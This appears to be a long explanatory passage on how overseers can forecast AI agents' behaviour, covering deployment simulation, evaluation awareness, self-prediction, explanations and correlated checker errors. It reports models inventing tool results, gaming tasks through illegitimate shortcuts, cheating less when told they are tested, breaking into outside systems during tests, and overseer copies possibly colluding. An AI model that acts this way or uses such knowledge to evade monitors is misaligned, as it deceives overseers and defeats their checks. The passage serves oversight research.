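The overseer runs a copy of the agent, with the same weights, on inputs taken from elsewhere to predict how often the agent will misbehave in a certain way. The overseer doesn't try to predict the agent's reply to any particular user.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine cover misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results, and awareness of tests. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the other forecasts retrospectively.

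They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. Challenging Prompts is an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour, and it covers nine of the categories. The previous-rate baseline assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54 percent). Three of the misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it recorded no violations by any model and so predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts for 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all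 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the larger changes.

Its estimates of the rates themselves were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Over 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight line. But the real rates ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, and a forecaster can get a high correlation over such a range just by knowing which behaviours are common.

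The previous model's rates provide that knowledge without extra work, so they are the harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the study did not support the researchers' hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An overseer can't use this pattern to choose a method for each category, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Still, the previous-rate baseline can never predict a change, which is what a developer most needs to know about.

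The best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very different in quality. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

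Calculator hacking is when an agent uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so a developer relying on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, when in fact it tripled.

The method was better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have caught it in advance. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the whole period, and it was fairly common, so we don't know how well the audit detects rarer behaviour.

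An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of behaviour. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their rate at about 1 in 230,000, but the researchers set theirs at about 1 in 35,000, or 20/n, because they assumed that the audit was sure to detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure known behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

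### Where the forecasts went wrong

This kind of forecast can fail because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones, or because users start bringing the new model different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes with extra runs in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to prefixes from its own real conversations.

Any gap between those replies and GPT-5.4's real ones is environment fidelity error, since only the surroundings differ. To measure the error from prefix shift, the researchers compared the same runs with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 prefixes, where only the conversations differ. The two errors can cancel out. If the simulated surroundings halve the rate of some behaviour and the old prefixes double it, the forecast is right by accident.

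Flaws in the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. Without those flaws, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main flaw was that they generated the test replies with different software from what serves real users, and they have since corrected this. That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. But the four releases were all chat models from one series. Prefix shift could be much larger for a model that can do things its predecessor couldn't, since people would use it for new kinds of work.

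Outside overseers have a harder time getting prefixes, because they can't see private conversations. Williams and colleagues simulated this limitation by using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

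### Agents that use tools

A chat reply needs little from the outside world, but a coding agent may call hundreds of tools on one ticket, and its next step depends on what they return. Giving a copy the real tools is dangerous because it could do the damage the overseer is trying to predict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

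Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and forecast how its successor, GPT-5.5, would behave in the same work. The simulating model could look up what the tools had returned in the original session and in other sessions. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it had read-only access to network services.

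To check the realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the model simulating the tools had none of this help. With all of the help, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Agents that recognise a test

A copy run is a good guide only if the agent would act the same way when its actions have real effects. An agent may act differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent leaks passwords only when it is confident that a ticket is real. Three million test runs without a leak would show that it almost never leaks passwords in tests, but not whether it leaks them on real tickets.

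Current models are good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore safety lab, found the same ability in several Chinese models. Models may notice tests less often when nobody asks about them.

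Anthropic has measured its models' unprompted awareness of being tested by examining their internal states during automated safety audits. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

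Experiments on that question have had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative test that gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. An overseer that announced its tests would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

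In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite bias. They studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six models handled these worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. Awareness of being tested can therefore make results too optimistic or too pessimistic, so an overseer can't correct for it with a fixed margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

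Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

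In that comparison, though, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice this. Li and colleagues found that a model's style affects how real a transcript looks to other models, and that regenerating as many as the last nine messages doesn't remove the effect. GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing. In its reasoning, it mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, and in 2.2 of every 100,000 in real use. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

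An overseer as capable as the agent can check a simulation by trying to tell it apart from the real thing, as the GPT-5.4 discriminator did. If the overseer can't tell them apart, there is a fair chance that the agent can't either. But the agent in that experiment was GPT-5.5, a newer model than the discriminator, and even an equally capable agent may notice clues that the overseer misses, as Mahran expects of agents built in different ways.

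## Asking the agent, or a similar model, what it would do

Asking a copy of the agent what it would do costs much less than running the copy through a whole ticket, which can cost as much as having the agent do the work. The company could show the copy the login ticket and ask whether it would edit a test file while fixing the bug. If the ticket and question total 5,000 tokens and the answer is 100 tokens, the forecast costs about 4 cents at Anthropic's standard prices, compared with $20 for a full run.

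An overseer as capable as the agent could ask itself what it would do in the agent's place. If the two models had similar training, they will probably approach a task in similar ways. The agent may still have an advantage called privileged access, which is information about itself that an outsider can't get by watching it.

If resembling the agent is enough to forecast its behavior accurately, any closely related model can make the forecast, and the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's honesty. But if the best forecasts need the agent's privileged access to itself, only the agent can make them.

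### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of privileged access on models that are now well out of date. They placed a prompt inside a question about the model's own behaviour. For example, they asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model can reproduce the response itself by ignoring the question and answering the prompt. Other questions asked whether the model would give an even or odd number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

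The experiment compared two kinds of predictor.

1. The researchers recorded a model's real responses and trained the same model on 30,000 questions and answers about them. This is the self-trained model.
2. They trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model. This is the cross-trained model.
3. They tested both on six sets of prompts that they had kept out of the training.

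Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, but after training on Llama's behaviour it predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so general ability can't explain both gaps. Training on more than about 10,000 examples didn't improve GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama.

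Self-trained models also kept up with changes in their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new questions about itself. This changed how it answered other prompts too. On the prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This would be useful to an overseer whose agent gets regular updates, but forecasts that are right about a third of the time are not very reliable.

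Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its response internally and then picks out the property it was asked about, a process they call self-simulation. If so, the agent still carries out its own computation, but only as much as fits before its first token. That would explain why the models failed on longer responses, where they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. These questions asked about the length of a response, the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. A coding agent's work on a ticket is far longer than a film review, and it depends on what the tools return.

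The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure. Asked whether Llama would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. An overseer is likely to ask this kind of question, since it concerns a class of action.

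### Self-knowledge or resemblance

GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers and had different training data. A model might predict itself better than another model can because it resembles itself more, not because it has any special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* on 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting values.

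The researchers used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences show which one it is more likely to write. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, then compared its answers with every model's probabilities, including its own. The answers matched similar models better than dissimilar ones. Once the researchers allowed for similarity, however, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The answers predicted a near-twin about as well as the model that gave them, but predicted neither very well, since the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result.

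These models weren't trained to predict themselves, and the study tested preferences between sentences rather than decisions about what to do, so it doesn't refute *Looking Inward*. But it does show that if a model predicts its own behavior better than one very different model does, that is weak evidence of privileged access.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. A model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same computing time or less. A patient who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer doesn't meet this standard, because a nurse could read the thermometer too. The standard suits an overseer and agent of equal capability, since it gives the overseer as much computing time as the agent.

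In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when told to write a "crazy" sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. Their judgements were no more accurate than those of other models that saw the same sentence, and no better than chance.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no self-advantage when two small models learned to predict how their own and each other's answers would change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses more favourable evidence, in which models trained to have randomly chosen preferences could report those preferences, which other models couldn't guess. These models may have stored a fact about themselves during training, though, rather than observed how they make decisions. An overseer may not mind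 where a correct answer comes from, but a stored fact can go out of date when the agent's behaviour changes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the evidence as a whole that models predict themselves better than others can because they have access to their own learned concepts. It adds that this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

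A related model trained on records of what the agent did may predict the agent's future behaviour about as well as the agent can, so the company shouldn't assume that the agent is the best source. The company can also check the related model's forecasts against the same records.

### What explanations add

A forecast about one ticket is of little use for the next, but an explanation might apply to many. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test and explains that the test covered a feature the company has dropped. If that was the real reason, the overseer can predict that the agent will keep a failing test for a feature still in use. Researchers measure how well an explanation lets an observer predict the agent's behaviour on changed inputs, and they call this counterfactual simulatability. Despite the name, the observer doesn't have to run the agent.

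Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score called normalized simulatability gain. Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. The gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If an overseer correctly predicts the agent's behaviour on 80 of 100 altered tickets without explanations and on 86 with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent, which means the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. If the explanations misled the overseer and only 76 predictions were right, the gain would be minus 20 percent.

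Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions with two possible answers. Most of the questions gave facts about a person and asked, for example, whether they had heart disease or were likely to leave their job. Each question was paired with a changed version, usually another real record that differed in one or two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs, and five other models acted as overseers.

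Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 percent. The gains varied more by subject, from an average of 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. Chance variation in a model's answers limits the possible gain. For one of the Qwen models, an overseer who always knew its most likely answer would have gained 78 percent, compared with 36 percent from its explanations.

Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five overseers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, though an overseer who believed its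 explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

Part of the gain could come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The agents' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. This is some evidence of privileged access, but other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

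### Overseers that ignore the explanation

In these experiments the overseer is a language model, and it may not use the explanation as the researchers intend. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. The classifier had made a mistake in half of the test cases, so an overseer that always gave the right category would score 50 percent. On several datasets, language models scored above 70 percent when they had only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer as the classifier in at least 40 percent of the cases it got wrong. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

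With the category names hidden, the highest-scoring explanation only revealed which category each label stood for and gave no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the cases where the classifier is wrong.

The score used by Mayne and colleagues solves part of this problem by giving no credit for predictions the overseer could make without the explanation. But a good explanation would still look useless if the overseer ignored it. And an explanation that helped the overseer solve the task itself would seem to reveal something about the agent even if it didn't.

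How much explanations help also depends on the overseer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked a weaker and a stronger language model to predict other models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted more answers correctly without explanations, so it had less room to improve. An overseer as capable as the agent may also gain less from explanations than a weak one.

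The same study tested 28 people. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. A company would greatly overrate explanations if it judged them by how much they reassured its reviewers.

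### Reasoning the overseer can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read this text as a self-report before the agent runs its next command. It may reveal more than an explanation written afterwards. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave an overseer model a passage and the answer that one of three small models had given to a question about it. The overseer then predicted the same small model's answer to a second question about the passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the overseer's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points. In their study of yes-or-no questions, however, the two kinds of explanation helped about equally.

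Much of the reasoning's benefit came from help with the passage rather than information about the model that wrote the reasoning. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Only the difference of about 6 points is evidence of anything specific to Llama.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. A coding agent might copy a fix from a comment in the code and then write reasoning that appears to derive it from scratch.

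An overseer also depends on the agent writing down its reasoning. If an agent can fix the login without writing a plan, the overseer may have nothing to read before the first command. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assesses how AI systems in general may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It draws on 25 expert interviews and other sources.

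Even a sincere answer to the wrong question can mislead an overseer. Suppose the company asks the agent whether disabling a failing test just to get a patch accepted would be harmful, and the agent says yes. An overseer who took that answer as a forecast would expect the agent to leave the test alone, but the agent could still disable it.

An agent can correctly judge that an action is harmful and still take it. The company should therefore ask the agent to predict what it would do, both on new tickets and on past ones, where the company can check the answers against the record. If the agent predicts that it would not disable a test on any of 200 past tickets, but the record shows that it did on four, the company can use those misses to judge how far to trust its next prediction.

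### The cost of similarity

An overseer that resembles the agent can predict the agent's actions by considering what it would do itself. This helps less in predicting whether the work will succeed, because the overseer will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent fixes the login for names with apostrophes in a way that breaks it for names with hyphens. An overseer that would have written the same patch may predict the patch accurately but also overlook the hyphens, and so wrongly predict that all customers can log in.

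In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models share mistakes. Accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. If two such models are each right 90 percent of the time, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both are wrong on 1 percent. The researchers' measure therefore removes the agreement expected by chance. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The measure is 0 for independent models and higher for models with more similar mistakes.

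In a study of 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, each model was compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes. These were open models from 2024 and earlier, so the figures don't show how similar today's best models are. But if the trend has continued, two equally capable overseers will share more blind spots the more capable they are.

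Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. When nine models marked answers from 39 models without an answer key, the correlation between mark and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of the correlation arose because more accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges, but the judges still favored similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

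The effect of shared mistakes on a pair of checkers follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose that one checker misses a share p₁ of faults and another misses a share p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of faults that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the share of faulty patches that both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the share added by their tendency to fail together. If each checker misses 10 percent of faulty patches, the first term is 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, the second term is 0.25 × 0.09, or 2.25 percent, and the total is 3.25 percent. Out of 1,000 faulty patches, about 32 would get past both checkers instead of 10. If the correlation were 1, the second checker would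 catch nothing that the first had missed.

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. It is about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between pairs of models when 15 open models judged whether the same statements were true. Neither model in a pair had written the statements, and the researchers note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output, as an overseer does.

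A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only a little lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within a family. With a different way of reading the activations, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

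The formula shows why a different family may help so little. These are the results for a company whose first checker misses 10 percent of faults:

| Second checker | Its miss rate | Correlation | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

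A checker from another family loses its advantage if it misses 15 percent of faults instead of 10. A more accurate checker from the same family does better than either. The share of false statements that both models accepted also ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs, so the company would learn more from testing the pair it plans to use than from knowing who developed the two models.

Binder and colleagues warn that models able to predict themselves might coordinate with their own copies without exchanging messages. An agent could then count on an overseer built from the same model to overlook misbehavior. The models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict themselves did not clearly get better at coordinating, but they could predict only short responses.

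To test a pair of checkers, the company normally needs faults it already knows about. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared mistakes without known faults. In separate conversations, the company asks each checker whether it accepts the statement that the patch keeps every existing login working, and whether it accepts the statement that the patch breaks at least one. Exactly one of these statements is true. If both checkers accept both statements, the company knows they have made the same mistake, even though it doesn't know which statement is false.

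The rate of shared error is at least the share of cases in which both checkers accept two contradictory statements. Suppose both checkers accept the false statement for 10 patches out of 100, and for 6 of those they also accept the true one. The company can be certain that both checkers made a mistake on those 6. On the other 4, both checkers reject the true statement, so their answers look the same as correct ones. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. It finds the fewest when the checkers rarely contradict themselves.

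## Predicting from goals and beliefs instead of computations

Running a copy repeats the agent's whole computation, and asking a similar model works only for what that model can figure out before it answers. An overseer can also ignore the computation and use an abstraction, which is a simpler description of the agent that keeps what a given question needs. For example, "the agent is trying to close the login ticket" leaves out billions of weights, but the overseer can use it to predict that the agent will probably open the code that handles logins.

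An abstraction can help even when nobody can predict a system's details without simulating every step. Physicists have shown this in systems much simpler than AI agents.

### Coarse descriptions of systems without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if learning its state after a million steps takes about as much work as going through all million steps. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this is discouraging only if you want to predict every detail.

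Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the idea on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all update together at each step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule sets the next colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. They tried to find a coarser version of each rule.

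1. They group the cells into blocks of N.
2. They run the rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, to see what the middle block becomes.
3. They give each possible block a label, using fewer labels than there are blocks. This is the step that loses information.
4. They check that the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next label. If they don't, the attempt fails and the researchers try other labels or another block size.

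When the check succeeds, the labels follow their own coarse rule, and one step of it gives exactly the same labels as N steps of the original rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three cells were black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore black only if it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier. This means the blocks follow rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256 rules. An observer can predict that a solid stretch of 60 black cells will be gone after 30 steps without working out any other cell, because the stretch loses one cell at each end each step.

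The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of the most complex. It failed for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they only lacked the computing power to find labels for these rules. They could test every two-colour labelling only for blocks of up to four cells.

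Some of the information they discarded had no lasting effect. With blocks of six cells, swapping certain pairs of patterns in rule 146 has an effect that dies out within a few steps. But the black-or-white labels also discard details with lasting effects on individual cells. Swapping one block for another with the same label can change cells over an ever wider area without changing any label. An overseer would like similar abstractions for an agent. For example, the wording of a coding agent's first note may affect every later sentence it writes without affecting whether it edits a test file.

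However, the questions that are easy to answer may not be the ones people want to ask. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of it in which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. This shows only that one particular five-cell pattern can't appear after the start. Their coarse version of rule 184, a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, is more useful. Counting the cars in each pair of cells shows where the road is empty, flowing or jammed without having to follow every car.

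### The intentional stance

People routinely predict each other from goals and beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this method in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and called it the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares it with two alternatives. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes the clock works as its maker intended and predicts it will ring at the time set on the dial. The design stance is much easier to use, but it fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium.

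The intentional stance has four steps.

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. Dennett's starting rule is that it believes the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if its beliefs are true.

The coding agent has read the ticket, so it probably believes that names with apostrophes break the login. If it wants to close the ticket, it will probably try to reproduce the fault, change the code that handles names and run the tests. The overseer can predict this without writing the patch.

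Dennett says the method predicts kinds of action better than exact actions. An observer using it can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but may be confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today. In chess, the observer can usually narrow the many legal moves to about half a dozen sensible ones.

He also imagines a contest between a person and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both hear Mrs Gardner ask her husband on the telephone to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The person predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including a moment of braking that prevents a crash. The person didn't need to know about the braking, because a man who wants to get home will usually deal with whatever happens on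 the road. The same reasoning supports Vingean confidence in outcomes.

An overseer can easily attribute goals to a system without predicting its behaviour. Dennett's example is a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is because it "believes" that it is at the centre of the civilised world. This explanation fits the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but we learn nothing new from it. Likewise, an overseer who decides what an agent wanted only after seeing what it did has predicted nothing. The method also gives no clear answer when a system isn't rational enough, as when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs.

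### What past behaviour shows about a new situation

An overseer usually has to infer the agent's beliefs from its past behaviour and then predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out the limits of such predictions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of causal mechanisms that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. They also assume that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility under this model. Utility is a number from 0 to 1 that the overseer can also observe.

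They also assume that the agent is grounded in its training environment, meaning that it is right about what its actions lead to there. That is, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every action d, where V is the set of observed variables, P̂ is the agent's probabilities and P is the real ones. The overseer knows the real probabilities for every action, so it can calculate which action the agent will choose in the training environment.

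In a new environment, the agent's choice may depend on parts of its world model that the old environment never tested. Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable if the overseer can rule out at least one action because no world model that fits the record makes that action the best. It is strongly predictable if the overseer can rule out every action but one.

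The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the overseer can tell apart directly. Blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1. A result of 1 means the patient does well. The AI has learned from ordinary patients. The overseer wants to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives each result for treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

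| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | Results at pressure 1, first model | Results at pressure 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observations. Under both, treatment 1 is better for ordinary patients, with an expected utility of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for treatment 0. With blood pressure fixed at 1, treatment 1 is still better under the first model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under the second, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure has never been 1. The overseer can't tell which model the AI is using, so it can't rule out either treatment.

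Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out an action when somebody fixes a variable at a known value. For an action the agent might prefer, let p be the share of past cases in which the variable already had that value. Let q be the share in which it had that value and the agent also saw the same context as now (such as the patient's age), and let m be the average utility in those cases. Let p′, q′ and m′ be the same quantities for the action that the overseer hopes to rule out. The overseer can rule it out if and only if, for some other action,

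mq / (q + 1 − p) − (m′q′ + 1 − p′) / (q′ + 1 − p′) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from the preferred action, and the second is the highest it could expect from the other action. In a share 1 − p of the cases, the variable had a different value. Those cases don't show what would happen at the new value, so they all count as failures in the first fraction and as successes in the second.

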